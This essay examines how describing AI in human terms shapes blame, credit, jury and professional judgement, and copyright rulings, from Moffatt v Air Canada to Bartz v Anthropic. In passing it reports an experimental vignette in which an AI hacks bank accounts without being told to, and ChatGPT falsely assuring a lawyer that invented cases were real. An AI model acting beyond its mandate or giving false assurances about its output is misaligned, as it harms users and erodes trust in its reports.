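### Credit for a portrait

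An earlier experiment dealt with credit as well as blame. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after announcing that it "was created by an artificial intelligence". Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image, received all the money, though it had apparently used code that a programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used a similar story in which the AI was either an artist's tool or an artist in its own right. When the AI was an artist, participants gave more responsibility to it and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They shifted money in the same way, so the technologist received more of the proceeds from a sale but also paid more of a fine for breaching copyright. Human-centred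 wording therefore increased the technologist's share of the blame, whereas critics fear that it reduces the blame placed on the companies that build AI.

These results may not apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, a later experiment in four countries, found that people generally gave users more credit for good results when the model had been trained on the users' own earlier work, but that the type of model mostly made no difference to blame for harmful results. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI did different things in their two stories and was described differently, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

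*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied what the AI did. In its stories, an AI system hacked bank accounts to make money for a user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. These differences are far larger than any that Petersen and Almor or Joo found on separate scales. In another of the paper's experiments, adding the developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

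The comparison suggests that agentive framing could do real harm when it leaves out a person's role. "The AI hacked the accounts" is true of both stories, but a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell that in one of them a person gave the order. The omission is more of a danger than the verb, and a reporter can mention the person without changing the verb.

### The airline's chatbot

Companies have occasionally tried to distance themselves from their software's answers to customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied. The airline refused because its policy, on a page linked in the answer, did not allow claims after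 travel.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is famous for one passage, in which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was suggesting its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own conduct. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

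The passage is Rivers' paraphrase, although people often repeat it as the airline's own argument. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. That argument would also have covered a human employee at a call centre. Comparing a chatbot to a person need not help a company, because the law generally holds employers liable for what their employees do at work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if courts treated an AI system like an employee, its whole share of fault would pass to the company.

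Rivers applied the ordinary rule that a business must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. He found that Air Canada had not done so, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in compensation. He did not have to decide what kind of thing a chatbot is, and the airline gave him no information about how this one worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's launch, so it may not have involved a language model.

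The *Moffatt v Air Canada* decision has attracted more attention than its legal weight deserves. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024) calls it an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

### Grok's "apology"

Journalists have been easier to mislead than the tribunal was. In January 2026 there was an international outcry over people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts that Reuters asked xAI for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reuters also found a post from Grok's account expressing deep regret and adding that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Grok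 had generated the post because a user asked it to write a "heartfelt apology", and nobody at xAI had issued a statement.

Reuters used the post in its story and headline, both of which it later amended, and other outlets adapted the report. *Newsweek*'s headline said that Grok "Apologizes", and CNBC's said that the bot was "fixing safeguard 'lapses'". The *Guardian*'s subheading reported that "xAI says it is working to improve systems". Ball quotes the writer Parker Molloy, who called this kind of framing a gift to companies that do not want to answer for their products' failures.

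The headlines contain two different mistakes. "Grok apologizes" is agentive framing, but readers can at least see that the words came from the chatbot. The *Guardian*'s line makes the company the subject, as critics of agentive framing would prefer, but is more misleading because xAI had said nothing of the kind. The *Guardian* would have avoided this mistake by asking who at xAI had approved the statement, but not by using neutral verbs.

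### Experiments and institutions

In Moffatt's case, the tribunal put none of the blame on Air Canada's chatbot, whereas the experiments suggest that people would put most of the blame on the company and a little on the software. The tribunal could only order a party to the dispute to pay, and Air Canada was the only party that could have kept the website accurate. Legislators can also decide in advance that software takes no share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that requires courts, in certain discrimination cases, to divide fault among the developers and deployers of automated decision systems, with none assigned to the system.

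News reporting has no equivalent rule. The experiments tested whether readers blame software for harm, but the Grok case raised a different problem, which none of them covered. Generated text made a company appear to have admitted a failure and started to fix it. This could reduce pressure on the company even among readers who held it entirely responsible, though nobody appears to have measured whether it did.

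Most complaints never reach a tribunal or a newspaper. Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and got a decision 15 months after the flights. A customer who hears that "the system made a mistake" and gives up leaves no record, so decided cases can't show how often that explanation ends a complaint.

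## Does it sway jurors, lawyers and other professionals?

If human-centred wording sways jurors and judges, it could affect who pays damages and who goes to prison. Researchers have studied how ordinary people judge AI systems far more than how judges, lawyers or doctors do. Most of the experiments closest to a courtroom varied what a system could do, or who had supposedly written a document or recommended a sentence. One that did vary human-centred wording involved factory workers and a robot. None tested whether judges rule differently when they read that a system "knew" about a danger than when they read that it had recorded the danger.

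### What people mean by "the robot knew"

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A case can therefore depend on whether the defendant knew about the risk.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute this kind of knowledge to a machine. The 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who managed a farming company's potato fields and used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI "which can make its own decisions". Half of the versions stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and half that Jarvis did not. In some versions a dry season followed and many people fell ill, while in others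 rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. They also considered its action just as wrong, though they blamed it somewhat less. On average, they did not think any of the three wanted to pollute the water.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people are speaking figuratively when they say that a robot knew something. They showed participants four statements on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. If participants had been speaking figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot. They showed no such preference, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people attribute real knowledge to AI systems.

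That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Where participants agreed that the robot knew, they had already read "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so they may only have been repeating it. They also rated each statement separately, so someone who took "knew" loosely could agree with all four. The quotation marks would normally suggest that the human employee didn't really know, but they made little difference even for him, so participants may have overlooked them.

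In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart accept that stories like theirs may suggest something close to human agency. They report a related experiment with 347 people, this time varying the robot's abilities. Every version of the story stated that the robot, Jarvis, was aware of a 20% probability of pollution. The basic robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced one had all of these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking.

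Participants were much less willing to say that the basic robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. Giving the advanced robot something like emotions made no further difference. Participants therefore didn't simply accept the word "aware" when they had other facts about what the robot could represent. If jurors reason the same way, an expert who explains what a system can and cannot do may influence them more than a lawyer who says it "knew".

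Kneer and Stuart also found that participants judged the farming company more reckless for using the basic robot than for using a more advanced one. They report that participants blamed the company more as well, and warn that attributing rich mental states to AI could shift blame away from people. However, the difference in blame fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the robots differed in their abilities as well as in how the story described them.

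More reassuringly, participants in Stuart and Kneer's first experiment blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there is real damage, people look for a human who can answer for it. The evidence for the difference in blame is also thin, with p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it did not.

### What this means for mens rea

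A prosecutor can't put a robot on trial, but a juror's belief that a robot acted recklessly could affect their verdict on a person or a company. The juror might blame the company more, reasoning that it must have known whatever its software "knew", or blame it less, reasoning that the software, not the company, made the reckless choice.

A similar problem arose in civil law in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew the other was making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That is a better question for jurors than whether the software knew, because they can answer it with evidence such as emails and testimony.

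In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery finds it hard to imagine a jury deciding that a machine wanted someone to die, but easier to imagine a jury deciding that the machine was indifferent to the death. Avery points out that if the law allowed a jury to convict a robot, the jury could still convict the robot's manufacturer, programmer and user.

### When a person and a machine share control

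Avery's own experiments concern handoffs, in which a machine passes control to a person shortly before something goes wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel, and prosecutors charged the driver. Research on human performance shows that people do badly in this role because they stop paying attention, lose practice and trust the machine too much.

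In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents in which an AI system had told the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, even though some accidents happened soon after the handoff and some handoffs took place in torrential rain. Other groups of 30 gave almost the same answers when the top of the scale named the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4).

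A second experiment, with 130 people, added a comparison with a human adviser. In the scenario, a judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later suspected racial bias. When the recommendation came from an AI system, the average answer was 37.6, which placed more of the fault on the judge. The average rose to 46.8, close to an even split, when the recommendation came from a human expert.

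In these results, the blame fell on the person who took over from the machine, not on the software as some had feared. That could help the company just as much. The single scale has the same drawback as dividing blame into percentages, but both versions used it, so it doesn't explain why people blamed the AI less than the human expert.

Avery described both the AI and the human adviser as "a true expert at the task". This human-centred wording did not make participants see the AI as a moral equal. They rated its moral capacity at 17.6 out of 100 and the human expert's at 50.5. Avery suggests that people assign less fault to an AI because they think it lacks moral capacity, and reports a correlation between ratings of fault and moral capacity. But that correlation combined ratings of humans and machines, so it may only reflect the finding that people blamed the AI less.

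In a further experiment with 80 people, the difference disappeared when Avery explained how handoffs put people at a disadvantage. The average answer rose from 38.3 to 49.4. Avery said plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, which comes close to telling participants what to answer, and a real judge might not allow that explanation as a jury instruction. The result still suggests that jurors' views of fault can change when they learn how people and machines work together.

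### A human judge against an AI judge

In Japan, members of the public sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the verdict and the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked whether people in this role would defer more to a human judge or to an AI. They recruited 1,735 people for one experiment and 1,731 for another. More than half of each group failed at least one of three attention checks, which left 787 and 860 for the main analysis.

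Participants read about a killing and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). The judge and the AI always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either because he beat her or because she was tired of his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, who either had terminal cancer and wanted to die or had been pressing him to leave home.

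It made no significant difference who had recommended which sentence. The circumstances mattered far more. The average for the woman was 3.43 if her husband had beaten her and 5.20 if he had not, and the gap between the two versions of the man's case was even larger.

Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. Their results fit that explanation, because two equally persuasive recommendations would cancel each other out, but they fit equally well with participants ignoring both. Neither experiment included a group that received no recommendations, which could have distinguished these possibilities. Participants in the first experiment read that the AI had "ruled", but neither experiment compared verbs, so they can't show whether a less judicial verb would have reduced the weight of the AI's opinion.

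### Lawyers, doctors and factory workers

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) tested whether lawyers and law students judge a document differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. The researchers gave 33 lawyers and 42 law students two short documents in which a tenant acknowledged a debt. People had written both documents, but each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated" and the other labelled "human-crafted", with the labels swapped for about half of the participants.

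On a five-point scale, the documents scored 4.69 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Of the 75 participants, 35 scored the document with the human label higher, and only 7 scored the one with the AI label higher. The label seemed to influence the students more than the lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance. Nobody found a legal defect, and the comments that mentioned the legal requirements said the documents met them.

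The experiment took place in early 2024, when lawyers had good reason to be wary of documents from ChatGPT. Seeing the two labels side by side may also have encouraged participants to compare humans with AI. The labels described where a document came from and did not attribute a mind to the program. So the study shows that a few words can affect a lawyer's judgement of an unchanged text, but it does not show that words like "understands" or "knows" would do so. The labelling also made lawyers more suspicious, whereas critics of human-centred wording fear that it makes people too trusting.

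A 2021 experiment led by the psychologist Susanne Gaube found something similar among doctors. It gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with advice from human experts, some of it falsely labelled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but doctors with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made both groups' diagnoses less accurate, whatever its label. Doctors may still follow a source they say they distrust, which is another reason to measure what professionals do as well as what they say.

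In *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) varied human-centred wording in an online experiment. The workers had no experience of collaborative robots, which work beside people without a safety barrier. A humanlike description increased trust among workers who saw the robot as cooperating with them, but not among those who saw it as a competitor for their jobs.

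*It's not Paul, it's a robot* (Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, 2023) reports a follow-up laboratory experiment in which students worked with a real robot. According to Kopp's dissertation, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing* (2022), the wording had no significant effect on how the students saw the robot, but working with it increased their trust considerably. The students differed from the workers in their attitudes to robots and in what they already knew about them. The setting also changed, so the experiment doesn't show that knowledge protects people from loaded wording. A few minutes with a real robot may have outweighed anything the students had read about it.

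### The lawyer who asked ChatGPT

The best-known professional failure involving a chatbot is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case about a passenger's injured knee. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the others were in reputable legal databases. As Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers. He fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them.

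A lawyer who doubts a colleague's citation can reasonably ask where it came from, because the colleague may remember looking it up. Schwartz questioned ChatGPT in the same way, but it had not looked anything up. It generated its assurance the same way it had generated the citations, so the assurance added almost no evidence that they were real.

It is much less clear that human-centred wording caused his mistake. Schwartz told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of "super search engine". People expect the documents a search engine finds to exist, even though few think it has a mind. His explanation suggests that he misunderstood where the text came from, and an impersonal verb such as "retrieves" could have encouraged the same mistake. ChatGPT's false assurance was part of its own humanlike output, so changing how journalists or companies describe the program would not have removed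 it.

Many similar cases have followed. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other false content (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By November 2026 it contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate count of confirmed and suspected UK cases reached 100 in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people responsible had most often used chatbots.

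These counts don't measure how often lawyers fail to check citations. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people without legal training who represented themselves. A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court then mentions it in a decision. The use of AI in legal work has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. An increase in cases could therefore reflect wider use of AI, better detection or less careful checking.

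The counts also don't show what people believed about the software. A litigant may file a false citation because they think the chatbot knows the law, because they think it searches a database, or because they are short of time and hope the citation is right. An experiment could separate the effect of wording from the other causes. Researchers could give two groups of lawyers the same research memo, containing a few nonexistent cases, and tell one group that the tool that produced it "knows case law" and the other that it "generates text about case law". They would then count how many citations each group looked up.

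### Is "hallucination" the wrong word?

Charlotin's database and most news reports call these errors hallucinations. In psychiatry, to hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there. Around 2000, computer-vision researchers used the word approvingly for programs that added plausible detail to blurred pictures of faces. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation later applied it to output that the source text did not support, and that meaning became widely known through chatbots.

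One objection to the word "hallucination" is that a language model that generates a false citation has not misperceived anything. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argues that the word suggests a program that is trying to report the truth and has misperceived it. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They count ChatGPT's true statements as bullshit too, because the same process generates them.

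Calling chatbot output "bullshit" is a useful reminder that even a correct citation needs checking. But the word also describes human behaviour, and a program without concerns is not indifferent in the way a careless speaker is. The claim that nothing in the program tracks truth also looks weaker since Sutradhar and Roger found internal signs that a model registers some statements as false.

In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo objected to the term "hallucination" on different grounds. They argued that it is inaccurate and stigmatises people who hallucinate by associating their symptoms with a faulty product. Their concern about harm to patients would stand even if everyone understood what a chatbot does.

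"Hallucination" can also make an error sound like an illness that nobody caused. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that language models produce confident falsehoods partly because standard tests reward lucky guesses but not admissions of uncertainty. People designed those tests and chose to train models to do well on them. In a legal case, "the AI hallucinated" also leaves out the person who filed the document without reading the cases it cited. The judge in *Mata* did not overlook that person, and his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" described the document rather than the program's state of mind.

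Some critics prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the term in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. In neurology, patients who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive anyone. This is closer to what a chatbot does when it completes a citation, though the term still describes a human symptom. "Fabrication" avoids the medical comparison but can suggest an intention to deceive.

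For a lawyer, the more serious weakness of all these terms is that they are vague. The warning "some of the cases cited here may not exist" is more useful than "this tool may hallucinate" because it makes clear what to check. It also requires no theory of what happened inside the program.

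## Have comparisons with human learning changed copyright rulings?

Several judges have had to decide whether training a language model on books is like teaching a person to write. Because judges publish their reasons, these copyright cases come closer than any experiment so far to showing how such comparisons affect rulings. In *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, Smit (2026), a lawyer and historian at Leiden University, argues that the comparisons can change the result. He thinks that lawyers picture AI as a brain, often without noticing, and so reason about it as something that learns and remembers. *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, a shorter version of his argument published by Wolters Kluwer, states that these metaphors "precede legal analyses" and can silently affect the outcome.

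Alternatively, judges may decide on other grounds and then pick a comparison that makes the decision sound natural. A judge's written reasons alone can't show which explanation is right, since the judge may finish writing them after deciding. But the two explanations lead to different expectations. If the comparison influences the ruling, judges who accept it should tend to rule differently from judges who reject it.

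### The four factors of fair use

Developers copy books, articles and other works in order to train models on them. In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is usually unlawful unless it counts as fair use, which judges decide by weighing four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose.
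2. **Nature of the copied work.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. **Amount taken.** Copying a whole work is harder to justify than copying part of it.
4. **Effect on the market.** Judges ask whether the use harms the market for the original work.

There is no formula for combining them. In the cases about AI training, judges have disagreed most about the first and fourth.

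### Schoolchildren in one ruling, a product in the next

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. The authors themselves argued that training Claude was like training a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. The argument was risky because authors have no right to stop people learning to write from their books.

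The authors who sued Anthropic compared training a model to teaching a person, and Judge William Alsup used the comparison against them. On the first fair use factor, he wrote that "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts", and that it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they remembered a book or drew on it. He compared Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer" and found the training "quintessentially transformative". On the fourth factor, the authors feared that the models would flood the market with competing works. Alsup likened this to complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well" and said that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

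In his ruling of 23 June 2025, he held that the training was fair use but that downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, and Smit notes that the settlement mainly concerned the library. The comparison with a human reader also fits the ruling on the library, because being allowed to learn from a book doesn't entitle a person to steal it.

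Two days later, in the same federal court, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. He wrote that teaching children was "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He said Alsup's "inapt analogy" did not justify "blowing off the most important factor", the fourth fair use factor.

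Chhabria also rejected the comparison on the first factor. He reasoned that a model takes statistical patterns from a book through a process repeated billions or trillions of times, and that Meta was building a tool for anyone to use rather than teaching one person. He still agreed with Alsup that the training was transformative.

On the fourth factor, Chhabria thought a model could harm authors even if it never reproduced a sentence of their books. For example, a flood of cheap generated romance novels could reduce sales of human-written ones. He expected this kind of harm, which he called market dilution, to make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had not produced the evidence to prove it, so Meta won.

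| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human learning | Accepted | Rejected |
| First factor: was training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth factor: does competition from output that copies nothing count as harm? | No | Yes, if the authors can prove it |
| Who won on training | Anthropic | Meta, because the authors lacked evidence |

The comparison with schoolchildren made no difference to the first fair use factor, on which both judges reached the same result. On the fourth, they disagreed about whether copyright protects authors from competing works that don't copy theirs. That question doesn't concern how children learn, and Alsup could have answered no without the comparison.

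Alsup's comparison may still have done some harm, because picturing a model as a classroom makes it easy to overlook that a school takes years to produce a handful of writers, while a model can generate a book in minutes. The comparison is the best evidence for Smit's thesis in the two rulings, but it was one step in Alsup's reasoning. Anthropic might have won on training without it, since the authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books.

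Smit sets out Alsup's argument in three steps: copyright leaves people free to learn, AI training is learning, and therefore copyright leaves companies free to train AI. He objects that the second step is only a metaphor, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But for a legal comparison, the two things need only be alike in the ways that matter to the rule. Smit concedes in a footnote that Alsup may have thought them similar enough to treat alike, but says Alsup should then have explained why. That complaint is fair, and Chhabria's opinion shows what such an explanation would have had to address.

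### The same comparison on the other side

The comparison has also been used against AI companies. In *Kadrey*, a group of law professors supporting the authors compared training with human reading to argue that training was *not* transformative. People have always learned from books, they said, so a company that copies books for a model to learn from is using them for an ordinary purpose. They added that wanting to gain knowledge or skills from a work has never been enough to make copying it fair. A student who photocopies a whole textbook to avoid buying it can't defend the copying by saying that they learned from it.

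Their argument points to a weakness in Alsup's version. A company has to copy a book to train a model on it, whereas a person can read the book without copying it. People's freedom to learn therefore doesn't settle whether fair use allows the company to make the copy.

The best-known scholarly defence of AI training, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's *Fair Learning* (2021), doesn't depend on machines learning as people do. Lemley and Casey argue that copying should usually be fair if its purpose is to reach the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts and ideas. For example, a company that copies photographs of stop signs to train a self-driving car is interested in what stop signs look like, not in how the photographer framed the shot. They accept that the question is much harder when a developer trains a system to produce songs in the style of a particular singer.

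Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, argues against fair use in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*. In her view, a developer who trains a chatbot on novels wants their expression, because the way authors put words together is what makes the novels useful for training. She rejects the idea that the model extracts facts and ideas and leaves the expression behind. If she is right, Lemley and Casey's argument about stop signs does not extend to novels.

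The scholars disagree mainly about what a model takes from a work, which is partly a question of fact. The word "learn" obscures this disagreement because people use it both for picking up an idea and for memorising a poem. President Trump, who has also made the comparison with human learning, said that AI should be free to read an article and learn from it but not to copy it, though the two are not always easy to separate.

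### When a model "memorizes" a book

Computer scientists say a model has memorized a text if it "encodes details from its training data" in a way that lets it generate something very similar to that text. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. Smit cites one such study, which found that a Llama model had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Estimates of the share of training data that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be a billion tokens.

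Language models memorize text as a by-product of training, which makes a passage more probable each time it appears in the training text. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If it gives each token a probability of 0.5, the chance is about one in a million billion. A model can therefore reproduce a passage reliably even though nobody could find the words by inspecting its weights.

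Companies have used human comparisons to argue that a model holds no copies. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that after training, its models have no access to the text they were trained on, "much like a person who has read a book and sets it down". The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz pointed out that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorisation, "otherwise memorising a poem could land you in court".

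Smit calls this kind of argument a "reverse reductio". The speaker treats the model as a person, then points out how absurd it would be to apply the law to people. Smit replies that human memories change and fade, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. More importantly for copyright, people have downloaded Llama models more than a billion times, which they can't do with a reader's brain.

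Courts faced a similar problem with piano rolls, the perforated paper that made mechanical pianos play. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of the music because people couldn't read the tune from it. The same year, countries revising the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gave composers rights over mechanical reproductions. European Union law now covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". Under a rule that broad, a judge doesn't have to decide whether an object resembles a brain before asking whether people can recover the work from it.

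The Munich Regional Court took roughly this approach in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued over German song lyrics. The court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of several of them. It also held that the EU's exception for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, could cover copies made for training but not copies that remained in the model.

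The ruling fits poorly with Smit's thesis. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court held that "memorized" lyrics are copies, so it accepted the human-sounding word and still ruled against the AI company. The court may have been able to do both because the term has a precise technical definition, which "learning" lacked in Alsup's ruling. Smit expects the Court of Justice to settle the question for the EU in *Like Company v. Google*.

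People often contrast the Munich ruling with *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided the same month. The judge held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain copies of Getty's photographs and was not itself an infringing copy. But Getty had not argued that the model contained copies. Stability had trained the model outside the UK, and Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, and that this was enough to make the model unlawful there. The two courts therefore answered different questions, so the difference between their rulings can't be due to one judge accepting the idea of machine memory and the other rejecting it.

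### Who owns the output?

A third group of cases concerns whether a person who generates a picture with AI owns the copyright in it, which is a separate question from whether the AI itself could be the author. In these cases, courts either call the system a "tool" or describe it as acting independently.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in an image he had made with Stable Diffusion because "in essence, it is still humans that use tools to create". The court compared the program to a camera. Cameras removed the need for painting skills, and smartphones made photography even easier, but a photograph can still reflect the photographer's choices. Later Chinese courts mostly followed this reasoning. One refused copyright largely because the user had not saved her prompts.

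The US Copyright Office reached the opposite conclusion that year. Kristina Kashtanova had made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and described Midjourney as an assistive tool. The Office replied that Kashtanova had not controlled Midjourney as a user controls a tool, because it generates images "in an unpredictable way". The Office also refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture for which Jason Allen said he had used 624 prompts. In that decision, it drew on an earlier case about a large garden in Chicago, whose designer could not claim copyright because wind, animals and disease had shaped so much of it.

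In the first German decision on the question, about three AI-generated logos, the judge also refused protection. Wolters Kluwer reports that he wanted the system to be, "figuratively speaking", more like an aid than something autonomous, so he was at least aware that he was using a metaphor.

Comparisons with people appear on both sides of this dispute as well. Qian Wang, a critic of the Beijing decision, argues that giving copyright to someone who writes a prompt is like giving an art teacher the copyright in thirty students' paintings because the teacher set the assignment. Smit points to Peter Paul Rubens, who was still the author of his large canvases when apprentices filled in parts of them, as long as they followed his design. The painters are human in both examples, so the different answers depend instead on how far someone else decided what the picture would look like.

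No metaphor is needed to decide whether writing a prompt is enough for copyright. Most image generators of the type used in these cases start from random noise, which depends on a "seed" number. Smit says there are usually 4,294,967,296 possible seeds, so one prompt can produce that many different pictures. If writing the prompt were enough for copyright, the person who wrote it could own them all, which would come close to owning an idea.

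Both China and the United States require a human creator, so Smit attributes the contrast between them to the choice of metaphor. But he also observes that lawyers call a system "assisting" when the user has enough control and "generative" otherwise. If so, the label follows from a finding about control, which fits the rival explanation. The countries may also differ in how much control they require. The evidence varied between cases too; Allen, for example, repeatedly refused to show the Copyright Office his prompts.

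### "Learning" in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The strongest support for the rival explanation comes from Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence, the longest-running American case on AI training. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with passages that they graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS.

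Judge Stephanos Bibas described ROSS's program as studying and learning, but later ruled against the company. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury, writing that the copying would be transformative if the program "only studied the language patterns" of the headnotes to learn how to quote from court opinions (Morrison Foerster, *Reuters v. ROSS*). In February 2025 he ruled that the copying was not fair use, explaining his change of mind with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" (District of Delaware, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). He later acknowledged that the issues were "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

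On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the 2025 decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. This was the first American appellate ruling on copying to train AI. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion uses the word "learn" freely (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). In describing the facts, she wrote that the program "had to learn" what made a passage responsive to a question. A footnote defines machine learning, much as textbooks do, as software analysing data "to learn how to perform a task" and improving with more data. She still called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found for Thomson Reuters.

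Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasons factor by factor, and none of them involves comparing the program with a human reader:

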